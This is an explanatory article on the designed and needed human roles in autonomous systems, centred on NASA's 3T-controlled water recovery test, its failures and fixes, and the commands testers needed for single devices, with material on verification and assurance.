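# The continuing role of humans in supposedly autonomous systems for testing and assurance

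## Designed and needed human roles

An autonomous system selects and carries out its own actions toward given goals, without a person commanding each step. Engineers have built such systems to run spacecraft, life-support plants and road vehicles, and more recently have built AI agents to do programming and office work. These systems are appealing partly because they spare people from continuously controlling machinery that is far away or tedious to watch. People still test the parts separately, decide when the whole system can run alone, repair it, and judge whether there is enough evidence that it is safe.

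A system that can run alone may still be unusable unless people can command its parts. Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery report in *Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System* that their control software for a NASA plant that made waste water drinkable ran unattended for 98.75% of the test period. But the test engineers had to be able to command the plant at every level, down to single pumps and valves, during hardware build-up, functional testing and the first three months of operation.

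A system can be designed to need little human intervention and still allow it. In *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues describe the design goal as minimizing the need for human interaction while maximizing the capability for it. For example, an operator who rarely opens a valve by hand may still need a way to do so.

The designed human role is what the designers planned for people to do once the system was working. The needed human role is what people turned out to need to do to test the system, trust it, approve it and keep it running. Designers usually state their plan openly. *An Architecture for Trusted Long-Duration Satellite Autonomy* (Ludwig, Tuohy et al., 2026), for instance, presents satellites that navigate, carry out tasks and monitor their own health as a remedy for operations that rely heavily on ground control. The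 needed role becomes clear only when somebody builds and uses the system.

Dorais and colleagues roughly compare the designed human role with the needed one. A NASA timeline for a crewed Mars mission allotted each person one hour a day for monitoring, inspection, calibration, maintenance and repair. In a 90-day closed-chamber test at NASA's Johnson Space Center, four crew members spent roughly an hour and a half each day on maintenance and repair alone, even though they had 24-hour support from ground controllers and engineers and only a small subset of the systems a Mars base would have. The figures are not strictly comparable because the timeline assumed a crew of eight, and a smaller crew has fewer people to share the upkeep.

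A human role may be needed because of the judgment of the people responsible for a mission, rather than a shortcoming of the machine. NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, launched in 1998, carried control software called Remote Agent. Frost (2011), in *Challenges and Opportunities for Autonomous Systems in Space*, recalls the launch as a milestone that the autonomous systems community celebrated. Freed, Bonasso and colleagues, in *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, report that Remote Agent was originally meant to have full control of the spacecraft for the whole mission, but had only partial control for two weeks, during a non-critical period. They attribute the general reluctance to fly such software to mission managers, who mostly regard it as an unacceptable source of risk. Better sensors can remove a need that arises from poor sensors, but a need that arises from the managers' judgment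 lasts until they change their minds, with or without good reason.

### Automation and autonomy

Automation is the full or partial replacement of a function that a human operator used to carry out. Schermerhorn and Scheutz, in *Dynamic Robot Autonomy*, cite this definition as one of four meanings that roboticists give to "autonomy". The others are following orders that leave the exact steps open, choosing for oneself how to pursue one's goals, and appearing autonomous to a human observer. A robot can be autonomous in all four senses at once, which helps explain why people keep arguing about the word.

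Most engineers now want to distinguish automation from autonomy. Freed and colleagues illustrate the difference with two ways of turning a spacecraft. Under the traditional method, controllers send a list of timed actions, such as turning a thruster on at 12:05 and 27.2 seconds and off about two seconds later. If conditions on board differ from what the controllers expected, the spacecraft abandons the list and enters a nearly inactive safe state until a new list arrives from Earth. Under goal-based commanding, the controllers specify only which way the craft should point while its camera photographs a target. The software then works out which thrusters to fire, and fires none if the craft already points the right way.

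Military operators distinguish automation from autonomy in much the same way. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, they tend to think of automation as scripted and repeatable, like an autopilot that cannot steer around a thunderstorm, and of autonomous systems as self-directed and adaptive. IEEE's overview *Autonomy* treats autonomy as a matter of degree, and various authors have proposed scales of autonomy levels.

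The standard definitions of autonomy do not exclude people. NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) defines autonomy as a system's ability to achieve goals while operating independently of external control. It counts personnel and procedures among the elements of a system and allows an autonomous system to combine humans and machines in any way. A crewed base that operated without control from Earth would therefore qualify. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) uses a narrower definition. Its *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025) requires that the system achieve its goals "within delegated and bounded authority". Someone must delegate that authority and set its bounds, so this definition requires at least one human role.

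### Three separate claims

When people call a system autonomous they may be making any of these claims, and they often pass from one to another without noticing:

- The system can act without commands. This concerns how control works from moment to moment.
- Nobody is watching. This concerns staffing. Unattended operation means running with nobody present or continuously watching, though people may check at intervals.
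- The system needs nobody. This concerns everything on which the system depends, over whatever period the speaker has in mind.

No claim on the list implies the next. In life-support tests before the water recovery test, the control software of Bonasso and colleagues already ran without commands, but staff still kept watch day and night in eight-hour shifts, partly because other subsystems had no automation. A kitchen timer can run unattended without selecting anything.

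*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes self-directedness, which is freedom from outside control, from self-sufficiency, which is an entity's capability to take care of itself. People can give a machine a great deal of self-directedness by leaving it alone, but this does not make it more self-sufficient, and it may badly need help when nobody is there to give it.

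It is disputed whether any system can do without people entirely. Bradshaw and colleagues think none can, though they allow that some factory jobs are an exception. They quote the US Defense Science Board, an advisory body to the Pentagon, as saying that people supervise all machines to some degree. They also observe that virtually all of the most challenging deployments up to then, including military drones, NASA rovers and disaster-inspection robots, had people with expert knowledge in crucial roles. These examples show that people were involved, but not that the systems needed them. Bradshaw and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that people were, or should have been, part of the planning and the operation itself, beyond making up for what the machines could not yet do.

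*Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018) describes the idea that automation reduces manpower needs as a myth, because operators take on monitoring tasks that did not exist before. The total amount of work may still fall, but a designer who only subtracts the automated tasks from the old workload will get the needed human role wrong.

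Whether a system needs people also depends on the period considered, since it might run unattended for a few days but not for a whole winter. Dorais and colleagues treat the duration of autonomous operation as one measure of autonomy. By that measure, a rover that can manage for a year is more autonomous than one that can manage for a day.

### Phases of a system's life and the roles people play

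Much of the gap between designed and needed roles arises because designers picture the system only in routine operation. A system also goes through build-up, when engineers assemble and connect it; functional testing, when they check whether the parts, and then the whole, work; early operation, when it does real work but has little track record; and recurring periods of maintenance and fault recovery. Freed and colleagues expect mission managers to use minimal automation in the early stages, when uncertainty about performance is greatest. They expect life-support systems to run autonomously most of the time, because constant monitoring would waste astronauts' time, but with less autonomy during maintenance and when something has gone wrong.

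Across these phases, people act as testers, who exercise the system and compare what it does with what it should do; commanders, who choose an action in place of the automatic control; monitors, who follow the system's condition; and repairers. Two other roles are easier to overlook.

People can supply information that an autonomous system lacks. Dorais and colleagues note that some life-support processes have no sensors that are sensitive and reliable enough, so the crew has to take samples by hand and adjust the controls accordingly. Similarly, Freed and colleagues point out that the software cannot always confirm the state of the plant after a person finishes a manual task. If someone forgets to turn a valve back, the software may resume with incorrect information about the plant, and the person who did the work may be the only one able to correct it.

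A person can also be an approver, who decides whether the system may enter the next phase, run unattended or return to service after a fault. Bradshaw and colleagues hold that only people bear responsibility for consequences and decide how to delegate authority to machines. In their view, even if a program collected all the evidence and recommended a decision, a person would still have to answer for it.

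| Phase | What people typically do | Main roles |
|---|---|---|
| Build-up | Connect the hardware and try each device by direct command | Tester, commander |
| Functional testing | Run the subsystems separately, then together | Tester, commander, monitor |
| Early operation | Watch closely, step in, decide how much control to hand over | Monitor, commander, approver |
| Routine operation | Look in at intervals, supply readings that the sensors cannot | Monitor, source of missing information |
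| Maintenance | Suspend part of the automatic control, calibrate or replace parts, check the result | Repairer, commander, tester |
| Fault recovery | Find the cause, put it right, correct the system's record of its own state, allow it to resume | Repairer, source of missing information, approver |

The boundaries between roles are loose, and in a small project one person may fill every role. Fault recovery is the hardest phase for designers to specify in advance. AIAA observes that today's aerospace systems largely rely on humans to handle complex failures and events that designers did not plan for.

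The home thermostat is a convenient test of this scheme because it is about as simple as an autonomous system can be. As Dorais and colleagues describe it, the thermostat turns the heating on when the temperature falls below one setting and off when it rises above another. (Under the military operators' stricter usage it would count only as automation, but that doesn't affect the example.) It acts without commands, even in an empty house. Its designed human role is choosing the temperature.

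The needed human role is larger than the designed one. Someone mounts the thermostat on the wall, connects it to the boiler, and turns up the setting to check that the boiler starts. In the first cold week, someone probably looks at it more often than necessary. Later, an occupant notices that the bedroom is chilly, which a sensor in the hall cannot detect. When the boiler needs repair, the technician has to switch off the automatic control first, because the boiler could otherwise fire while the technician's hand is inside it. Bradshaw and colleagues, who also use the example, credit the thermostat with admirable self-sufficiency "at least until it becomes miscalibrated". It then keeps regulating to the wrong temperature and cannot detect the error.

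A home thermostat is easy to manage partly because home heating is independent of everything else, as Dorais and colleagues remark. On Mars, energy used for heat may leave another machine short an hour later. Someone who switches off one subsystem there for repair must also consider what the others will do.

### Verification, validation and assurance

Approvers need evidence, and engineers have several terms for the work of producing it, which non-specialists tend to use interchangeably. Verification means checking whether the system was built to its specification, and validation means checking whether it is fit for its intended purpose. Bradshaw and colleagues mention that a typical home thermostat is not designed to serve as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. A thermostat that met its full specification would pass verification but fail validation for a buyer who intended to use it that way.

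Testing can miss faults that other means of verification find. Freed and colleagues describe a study that used model checking to examine part of Remote Agent's control software. Model checking works exhaustively through the possible behaviours of a program or of a model of it, and here it found several concurrency errors (faults in the way simultaneous tasks interact) that testing had missed. The same kind of error, in a different part of the software, later brought the program to a standstill during the Deep Space 1 flight. The managers therefore had good reason to restrict Remote Agent to a non-critical period.

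Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence that others can examine, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. AIAA's definition also stresses gathering and exchanging information methodically, so a hunch does not qualify. Certification is the narrower determination by the proper authority that the system complies with the applicable law and standards. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Assurance and safety cases are both tied to a stated use because evidence about a thermostat in a house has little bearing on the same device in a greenhouse.

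Operator confidence, unlike assurance, is the willingness of the people responsible for a system to leave it in control, whether or not the evidence justifies doing so. A family that relies on its thermostat all winter without ever having checked it has operator confidence but no assurance. The thermostat may be excellent, but the family could not show anyone why they think so. Suppose it fails one night and the pipes freeze. The installer fits a new one, tests it against a reference thermometer and leaves a written record of the results. The family now has reasonable assurance for ordinary household use but little operator confidence, and the father gets up at two in the morning to check the dial.

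Bradshaw and colleagues name two similar mismatches. Over-trust is letting a machine operate too freely for its capabilities, and under-reliance is holding back a machine that is competent for the situation. Their example of under-reliance is NASA's early Mars rovers, which a large team of engineers micromanaged because a failure would have cost so much. These terms compare what people permit with what the machine can do. Assurance, however, depends on what people can show about the machine, so managers have little basis for relying on even a competent rover if it has no record that others can examine.

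## The NASA water recovery system that was built to run unattended

The engineers of NASA's water recovery test had no such record when they began, and they built one while the plant was running. The plant, in a laboratory at the Johnson Space Center in Houston, was a ground prototype of equipment for a space station or planetary base. Bonasso and colleagues published their account of the test in the spring 2003 issue of AI Magazine. Freed and colleagues, including two of the same engineers, later used the test as an example of how people come to trust autonomous control.

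Two teams with different aims worked on the plant. The water team, a group of microbiologists and chemical and mechanical engineers, owned the equipment. *Early Results of an Integrated Water Recovery System Test* (Pickering, Wines and colleagues, 2001) states the team's objective as producing drinkable water for at least six months, and *Integrated Water Recovery System Test* (Campbell, Finger and colleagues, 2003), written after the test had ended, gives the same objective. The controls team, which wrote the software, aimed to run the plant without people. While the hardware groups were setting their targets, the controls team proposed 95% unattended operation to get the water team to start thinking about autonomy.

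The controls team planned for test engineers to spend most of their time on unrelated work, check the plant occasionally from their offices, and be on call for problems (Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues, 2002, *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions*). The team's colleagues were used to watching consoles in a control room, and the team thought the change was too radical to be accepted quickly, so it introduced the change in stages.

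### The plant

Volunteers supplied most of the waste water. They gave urine, showered and washed their hands at stations that weighed each donation, and the staff added prepared solutions in place of the moisture that people breathe out. The water then passed through four subsystems:

- The biological water processor used bacteria to remove ammonia and organic carbon. Some of the bacteria lived on the inside of eight long coiled tubes, which the engineers called the nitrifier. A colony took one or two months to establish itself and could not go longer than five or six hours without circulating feed water.
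- The reverse osmosis unit forced the water at high pressure through membranes that hold back dissolved salts. It produced cleaner water and a concentrated brine.
- The air evaporation unit recovered more water from the brine. A wick soaked up the brine, hot air carried the water off, and the salts stayed behind on the wick, which lasted about 45 days.
- The post-processor removed the last traces of contamination with ultraviolet lamps and ion exchange beds, which are beds of resin that trap dissolved substances.

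The feed water contained about 600 milligrams of carbon per litre. The system was meant to reduce this to less than 0.5, compared with 1.5 in typical household tap water. NASA was interested in the design largely because of its low upkeep. The engineers projected that it would need 250 pounds of filters and other supplies a year, compared with about 3,000 for the system then planned for the International Space Station.

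The software had to handle more than 200 sensors and actuators, and the budget limited what those sensors could measure. At a meeting in the winter of 1999, the controls engineer objected to a type of pump that gave no reading of its speed. The alternatives were too expensive or could not work at the required pressure. The manager chose the cheaper pumps after the engineers agreed that the software could use the pressure in the tubes to determine whether a pump had responded to a command. Checking the response this way would take three to five minutes.

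The four subsystems were only loosely connected, which made them easier to run unattended. If high pressure caused the reverse osmosis unit to shut itself down, the post-processor would run on water from the evaporator until that ran out, and then both would go into standby. Meanwhile, water would back up in the biological processor, and its feed pump would slow and finally stop, leaving the whole plant idle without any overall command.

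### The 3T control software

The controls team used 3T, an architecture named after its three tiers. Its developers had designed it for robots that never ran longer than a few hours at a time.

The bottom tier consists of skills, which are small programs that read a sensor, operate a device or wait for a condition. The middle tier, the sequencer, has a library of procedures. It selects one that suits the plant's current state, breaks it into steps and activates the skills that carry them out. The top tier is a planner, which works out which tasks will achieve a goal and in what order, given the available time and resources.

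Flushing brine out of the reverse osmosis unit shows how the lower tiers work together. The sequencer selects the flushing procedure, which starts the feed pump, stops the recirculation pump and opens a path to relieve the pressure downstream before turning the main valve to its flushing position. Before each valve movement, the sequencer checks whether the valve is already in the right position and, if it is, skips the step. Otherwise it activates the skill that turns the valve and waits for the measured position to match the command. If they don't match within a set time, the step fails.

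3T handles such failures through a principle called cognizant failure, in which each tier can detect that it is failing at its task and pass the problem up. When a skill loses a condition it must maintain, it notifies the sequencer. The sequencer tries other procedures and, if none works, puts the equipment into a safe state. The planner can then make a new plan that accounts for the failures.

In the water test, the engineers running it supplied most of the top-level control. An automated planner had been useful in NASA's 1997 closed-chamber test with four crew members because waste burning had to be coordinated with the planting and harvesting of wheat. The water plant's subsystems mostly reacted to the water that reached them, so Bonasso and colleagues found that they could integrate the plant without automated planning. People chose the flow rates, decided when to take a unit out of service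 and moved the plant from one test configuration to the next. The top of the chain of cognizant failure was therefore usually a person, who might not look at the plant for several hours.

Cleaning the reverse osmosis membranes is an example of this top-level control. The software cleaned them automatically, at first after every eight cycles of about four and a half hours each. When the engineers saw that the water was getting worse towards the end of that interval, they experimented for over a week and a half before settling on every four cycles. They sometimes had to find a new interval every month, because the best one changed with new membranes and test configurations.

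### From shifts to occasional checks

The controls team wrote the initial software in about four and a half months, partly by testing procedures on simulated equipment before the real hardware arrived. It took longer to persuade the water team to go home at night and leave the system unattended.

| Period | What was running | Human presence |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before 2000 | Other life-support equipment, some of it not automated | Staff in eight-hour shifts |
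| Spring 2000 | Biological processor and reverse osmosis unit | A last check at about 11 pm, then round-the-clock shifts after a colony died |
| First two weeks of January 2001 | All four subsystems | Remote monitoring during the working week, with a member of the test team present overnight and at weekends |
| February 2001 to 15 April 2002 | All four subsystems | No overnight attendance, with a control engineer checking every six hours |

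Bonasso and colleagues mention three shifts a day in all previous tests, while Schreckenghost and colleagues mention two a day in the tests before 1997, when staff had to adjust the controls by hand. In the 1997 test, Schreckenghost and colleagues report, the new software typically needed only six to eight hours of console support a week, plus extra time for each waste burning, planting and harvest. The test's rules still required people to do their monitoring from the control room, and the life-support staff never had to give up control entirely.

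In spring 2000 the water team tried leaving the software unattended overnight. A power supply in one of the control racks had begun to fail, and the computers in that rack occasionally reset and set the pump speeds to zero, which cut off the bacteria's feed water. When this happened after the 11 pm check, the laboratory staff found the colonies dead in the morning. Regrowing the bacteria after the first loss took two weeks, and the team assigned people to watch the control system around the clock.

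At first nobody knew why the computers were resetting, and after a restart they could run for days without trouble. When the resets became more frequent over one weekend, the water team took both subsystems off software control and left the pumps and valves running at fixed settings, because it judged that a pump was much less likely to fail than the controls. The controls team replaced the power supply, but the water team waited two weeks before returning control to the software. The water team continued the night shifts for about two more weeks, until the software detected a real hardware fault, a failed nitrifier pump.

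All four subsystems were running by December 2000, and the full test started in January. The ion exchange beds then lasted so much longer than expected that the test would have taken too long, so the team cut the beds to a third of their size and restarted the test in March. The test itself ended on 25 December 2001, but the plant ran until April 2002 for a study of antibiotics.

The sources disagree about when overnight attendance ended. Bonasso and colleagues write that the water team allowed fully autonomous operation at the end of the first month, and that the plant stayed that way from February 2001. Freed and colleagues write that the life-support group decided after three months that it could leave the plant alone overnight. Bonasso and Kortenkamp helped to write both accounts. Bonasso and colleagues' 2003 article is probably more reliable because it is closer to the events and gives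 dates. The three-month figure may come from confusion with the first three months of operation, January to March 2001, when the test engineers still needed to be able to command the plant by hand.

### What the 98.75% measured

Bonasso and colleagues report that the software ran unattended for 6,684 of 6,768 hours, well above the 95% goal, with downtime of around six hours a month. These figures do not quite agree. The 6,768 hours equal 282 days, a little over nine months, which fits the period from the March restart to 25 December. The remaining 84 hours therefore come to about nine a month. Six a month would be right for the roughly fourteen months between February 2001 and mid-April 2002, so perhaps someone divided by the longer period. Either rate is low for software that was controlling experimental hardware.

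Bonasso and colleagues do not define an unattended hour, but they treat the remaining hours as downtime, which suggests that they were counting the hours when the control system was working. Schreckenghost and colleagues give the same figure, 98.75%, for how much of the time the software "operated continuously" over the whole year from spring 2001 to spring 2002. If so, the figure measures availability and would be the same even if an engineer had sat beside the plant every night.

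People were often around. Laboratory staff arrived as early as four or five in the morning. The controls team kept a duty roster, and the engineer on duty checked the plant every six hours, seven days a week, by dialling in remotely or reading the logged data in a web browser. Schreckenghost and colleagues describe the arrangement slightly differently, saying that one engineer was responsible for a week at a time, checked three or four times a day, and was on call to go to the laboratory.

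Engineers often had to go to the laboratory in person because the remote connection only let them monitor the system. For security reasons, the team did not try sending commands from outside the laboratory, though Bonasso and colleagues recall several occasions when restarting a subsystem from their desks or from home would have been convenient.

The interval between checks was also about as long as the bacteria could survive without feed water. If the pumps stopped soon after one check, the bacteria could be close to death by the next. The unattended plant therefore relied partly on these checks to keep running.

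### Failures and the changes that followed

The most damaging failures came from the computer network. About every six weeks, faulty data packets from the center's wider network made the sequencer break down and stop reading its messages. Unread messages then piled up in the server that connected the parts of the control system. After about an hour the server crashed, taking down the programs that ran the skills. Bonasso and colleagues report that these failures inevitably happened between the last check at night and the arrival of the laboratory staff.

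When the skills stopped, the pumps and valves stayed at their last settings. Once, this left the evaporator's condensate pump running. It emptied its tank and pushed air into the ion exchange beds, which the staff had to repack by hand. Another time, the biological processor's feed pump was left running slowly. The reverse osmosis unit drew off water faster than the pump replaced it, then sucked in air at high pressure, which ruined the membranes.

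Cognizant failure offered no protection here because it depends on a working tier above. The skills could report a problem to the sequencer, but they could not detect that the sequencer itself had stopped. The controls team therefore added watchdog timers, which trigger a protective action when an expected signal fails to arrive. If the skills for a subsystem received nothing from the sequencer for five minutes, they put that subsystem into a protected state. For example, the evaporator turned off its heaters and condensate pump, and the biological processor isolated itself from neighbouring subsystems.

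The timers protected the plant from network failures for the rest of the test. But the team installed them soon after the restart in March 2001, and the water team had been leaving the plant unattended at night since February. For some weeks, people were confident enough to go home while the software still lacked a safeguard it turned out to need.

The laboratory also lost power five or six times. The valves stayed in position and all the pumps stopped, so the main danger was again to the bacteria. The staff eventually learned to revive a colony after the longest interruption they expected, from the 11 pm check to the early morning.

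Hardware failures halted the plant about 25 times during the year-long test, or roughly once every two weeks. After each halt, somebody had to work out what every valve and pump had been doing. To speed this up, the controls team wrote a procedure that recorded the plant's state every thirty seconds. If the reverse osmosis unit had stopped twenty minutes into a phase, the sequencer could read this from the record, correct any valves in the wrong position, check that the right pumps were on, and resume at the twenty-minute mark. The staff still had to trigger the restart.

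Other faults appeared only because the test was so long. All the software the team had installed leaked memory, gradually using up the computers' working memory without releasing it, but this had no visible effect until the system had run for weeks. Sensors, a blower and a feed pump slowly wore out, often with symptoms that came and went. For about six months, neither team had the experience to tell whether a problem came from the hardware or the software. The controls team also had to replace almost every computer in the control system. Bonasso and colleagues conclude that automation must last longer than the hardware it controls if users are to accept it.

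### Work that still needed people

Even when nothing was broken, the plant needed regular attention. Sensor readings drifted, so engineers recalibrated the instruments and recompiled the affected software, which interrupted one subsystem for a few seconds. Staff also replaced the wicks. The water team had planned for part of this work, since two of the five test configurations processed water for only 18 hours a day to leave six hours for maintenance.

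The engineers rewrote more of the control software while the plant was running than anyone had planned for. The procedure for the condensate pump began with two methods, one for each situation the programmers had considered. Connecting the evaporator to the other subsystems required five more, and the engineers had to rewrite the original two. Later, as the wicks and membranes aged, the water failed the carbon limit more often and for longer. During these periods the software stopped updating its running average of the carbon level, so the average became less and less accurate. The engineers wrote a new procedure that kept the calculation going.

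The controls team could install changes like these without stopping the plant, because the sequencer picked up a revised procedure the next time it needed one. As a result, the software the water team was trusting in December differed slightly from the version it had approved in February. After the first month, the two teams discussed every such change at a weekly meeting before the controls team made it.

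The nitrifier caused the most work. The film of bacteria inside its eight tubes kept growing and narrowed them. If one tube clogged, more water went through the others and could tear away healthy bacteria. To prevent this, staff raised the airflow through each tube for several minutes until the excess film came loose, which they called sloughing. As the film matured, the tubes needed sloughing more often, and eventually staff had to come in at night and at weekends to do it, even though the plant was officially running unattended during the test. Tubes clogged when staff forgot or were late.

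About halfway through the test, the engineer responsible for the biological processor asked the controls team whether the top tier of 3T could take over sloughing the tubes. The team built a scheduler that compared each tube's pressure with its permitted maximum every hour. It ranked the tubes by that difference and by the time since their last sloughing, then started the same burst of air staff had been applying by hand. Towards the end of the last test configuration, the scheduler was sloughing one tube an hour, day and night. Bonasso and colleagues believe that the biological processor would not have survived the second half of the test without the scheduler.

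The scheduler still left some of the work to people. Staff could adjust the maximum pressure for each tube. The bursts of air eventually proved too weak to clear a few tubes, so staff went back to cleaning a filter and releasing pressure through hand-operated valves. Some of this manual work lowered the pressure enough to trigger an automatic shutdown, so the controls team had to let staff suspend it.

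Running the plant unattended also created new work. Freed and colleagues report that the life-support engineers, who now rarely watched the equipment, were slow to diagnose problems, so the controls team had to add displays, alarms and access to past data. One pleasant surprise was that the water team liked being able to see the plant from their desks, and they soon wanted more than the programmers had time to build.

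### Later life-support systems

Control of this kind did not become standard in space. Jones (2019), in *Controls and Automation Research in Space Life Support*, reports that the International Space Station's life-support equipment still used conventional controllers for its individual processors, and that normal operation took considerable human effort. The original 2004 specification for the station's water recovery system required it to detect, isolate and recover from faults automatically. NASA deleted the requirement in 2006 because it was too difficult to implement. Jones explains this partly by economics, since engineers have refined automatic control over decades and about a billion cars, but only one such life-support system was in operation.

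Jones also recalls a 2003 paper in which he and a colleague argued that simple, low-level control is adequate for life support, and that more advanced control adds complexity without clearly making the system more reliable. The water test partly supports this view. Most of the individual subsystems were straightforward to control, the planner had little to do for the first half of the test, and the worst damage began with a breakdown in the sequencer and its messages, which separate simple controllers would not have had. The sloughing scheduler is evidence against this view, although it was also a fairly simple program.

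The builders of 3T continued to develop it. *A Distributed 3T Control System to Manage Readiness Testing of a Cascade Distiller System* (Bonasso, 2008) describes a new version that ran a waste-water distiller autonomously and continuously during a year-long test. It still let people intervene in any part of the system or all of it.

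## Why subsystems are commanded by hand during testing

The water plant's engineers needed to command single pumps and valves because of the way people assemble and debug machinery. The same need arises in most systems made of several parts, for reasons that form a short argument:

1. The parts of a system become ready at different times, so engineers have to run some of them without the others.
2. Once the parts are connected, a fault is hard to locate, because different failures can produce the same symptom.
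3. To locate a fault, a tester has to put one part into a chosen state and observe the result.
4. An interface that accepts only high-level goals does not allow this, because the software decides which parts to use and when.
5. Testers therefore need commands at a lower level than goals.

The water plant's subsystems became ready at different times. The bacteria needed up to two months to grow while other units were still under construction, so the controls team suggested starting with only the biological processor and the reverse osmosis unit. The reverse osmosis unit's output was sent to a drain until the other two subsystems were ready. Partial operation remained useful afterwards. Bonasso and colleagues describe how staff who took a unit out of service could enter this on the display, and the other units then rerouted their water. When the evaporator was off, for example, the brine went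 to an overflow tank until it was running again.

Dorais and colleagues give an example of an ambiguous symptom. If the pressure in a tank reads low, the tank may be leaking, the pump may have blown a fuse, one valve may have failed to open, or another may have failed to close. The pressure may also be normal and the sensor broken.

Starting a process by hand lets someone watch it happen, which is useful because even plentiful data can miss it. The reverse osmosis unit cleaned its membranes in four minutes or less, but the plant's logs kept only one reading every five minutes, so they often missed the cleaning. The engineer who needed to count the cleanings had to wait for the controls team to write a detector that used more frequent readings.

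An interface that accepts only goals could still let a tester move a single valve, if an engineer defined "this valve is in the purge position" as a goal. That goal would in effect be a device command, because the tester, not the software, would choose which device moves. Software that handles failures well can also make testing harder. If one procedure fails, 3T's sequencer tries another, which is useful in operation but may keep a plant running despite a broken part that a tester is trying to find.

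### Command levels in the water plant

The control engineers already had screens for testing their own code, and they gave the water team the same screens. Bonasso and colleagues list commands at three levels:

- Single devices: turn one valve, run one pump or switch one relay. The software still makes its usual checks before and after.
- Procedures: carry out a sequence such as purging brine from the reverse osmosis unit. The software chooses the steps and their order.
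- Whole subsystems: start or stop the automatic operation of one subsystem, including running the biological processor by itself. The software does everything else within that subsystem.

The programmers had another screen for activating individual skills. When the hardware for a subsystem arrived, they checked each data channel, then tried the skills one at a time. They finished this low-level control within two weeks of each installation, and only then installed and tested the sequencer's procedures. If a purge failed at that stage, the engineers already had some evidence that the valve commands worked, so they could look at the procedure first.

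### Locating a stuck valve

Suppose a brine purge stops partway because the main valve has not reached its purge position within the time limit. The valve may have jammed or slowed, its position sensor may be wrong, or a wire may have come loose.

A tester who can only give the water plant goals can order another purge and read the log of procedure steps, which the engineers regularly used to trace anomalies. The log would show that the valve step had failed, but not whether the valve or the sensor was at fault, so the tester would have to start taking equipment apart.

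A tester with device commands can stop the unit's automatic operation and read the valve's position before moving it. In the water plant, the valve reported its position on three signal lines, one for each position. If only one line was high, the valve was in that position, and if all three were low, it was off. The software treated any other pattern as unknown, which would suggest a sensor or wiring fault. After reading the position, the tester can command the valve by itself while a colleague stands beside it. The valve normally took three or four seconds to turn.

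| What the valve does | Position reading | Water flow | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns promptly | Changes | Normal | The purge procedure, or a fault that comes and goes |
| Turns slowly | Changes late | Normal | Wear in the valve, or too short a time limit |
| Turns promptly | Stays the same | Normal | The position sensor or its wiring |
| Does not move | Stays the same | None | The valve, its motor or the wiring that carries the command |
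| Turns promptly | Changes | None | The pump, or another closed valve on the same path |

A designer can easily miss a closed valve elsewhere on the path. In *Using CONFIG for Simulation of Operation of Water Recovery Subsystems*, Malin, Flores and colleagues describe a designer who checks that a normally closed valve opens to fill a tank. The designer forgets a second valve on the same pipe, which is normally open but may have been closed by an earlier command. In operation, the mistake might go unnoticed until the tank was critically low and a device it fed had failed. A tester who can open the second valve separately can find the mistake in a few seconds.

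Even the single-device commands were not fully direct, because 3T skipped a movement if the valve already appeared to be in the requested position. If a broken sensor always read "purge", an order to turn the valve to purge would do nothing. The tester would have to order a different position first, or use the programmers' screen to activate the turning skill itself. The level at which a tester needs to give commands depends on how much of the software and instrumentation might be faulty.

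### The 1997 air-revitalisation test

Software layers can also become ready at different times, as they did in NASA's 91-day closed-chamber test in 1997. A physical and chemical system recycled the air for three of the four crew members, and a wheat crop in a separate chamber did so for the fourth. An incinerator periodically burned solid waste, using oxygen and producing carbon dioxide for the wheat. The 3T software moved these gases between chambers and storage tanks round the clock for 73 days.

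People were meant to supervise and intervene occasionally. In *Human Interaction Challenges for Intelligent Environmental Control Software*, Thronesbery and Schreckenghost (1998) write that people needed relief from watching low-level sensor data and controlling each piece of hardware individually. They also wanted people to have enough flexibility to deal with anomalies and novel situations.

Dorais and colleagues report that the designers let a person replace each tier of automatic control. A person could take over from the planner, which set the overall strategy, such as how to divide stored oxygen between the crew and the incinerator, or from the sequencer, which ordered the individual control actions. This let the engineers integrate the software from the bottom up. Once the skills could operate the valves, a person could do the sequencer's job until the sequencer was ready, and then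 the planner's.

The same design let engineers try new ways of moving gas during the test. An engineer could switch off the automatic transfer of either oxygen or carbon dioxide, reroute the flow by hand and return to automatic control. The manual commands still passed through the control software, which did not overwrite them while manual control was active. Without that rule, the software might have undone each experiment as soon as the gas levels moved away from their targets.

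The engineers also had to supply laboratory results when the software prompted them for a measurement that no sensor in the gas lines could provide. If they took a sensor out of use for calibration or repair, the software adjusted its control to work without it.

In earlier tests, engineers spent at least 16 hours a day, or 112 hours a week, at the life-support control workstation. In 1997, routine console support took six to eight hours a week. Each incineration took another six hours, every four days, and each harvest took three, every 16 to 20 days. The total was about 18 to 20 hours a week, more than half of it for incinerations. The true reduction was probably smaller than the difference between these figures, because the earlier one is for the life-support workstation and the later one is for gas transfer alone. Still, people spent far less time at the controls, even though they could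 take over any tier.

### Testing again after deployment

Maintenance requires further testing because a repaired or recalibrated part is effectively a new one. Dorais and colleagues expect the crew on a long mission to switch off all or part of a system's automatic control for calibration, battery recharging and occasional repairs.

Calibration shows why routine operation cannot replace a deliberate test. The water plant's electronics turned each sensor signal into a whole number, or count, and the software converted this to a physical value with a straight-line equation:

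value = *a* × count + *b*

As an instrument drifts, the coefficients *a* and *b* in its calibration equation, *p* = *a* × *c* + *b*, become wrong. To recalibrate a pressure sensor, an engineer needs at least two known pressures, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the sensor's counts at those pressures, *c*₁ and *c*₂. Then *a* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / (*c*₂ − *c*₁) and *b* = *p*₁ − *a* × *c*₁. The two pressures should be well apart, or a small measurement error will have a large effect on *a*. Automatic control usually keeps a pressure near one value, so somebody has to override it or take the sensor out and test it separately. The same applies to pumps, because the software used similar equations to convert the speeds it commanded.

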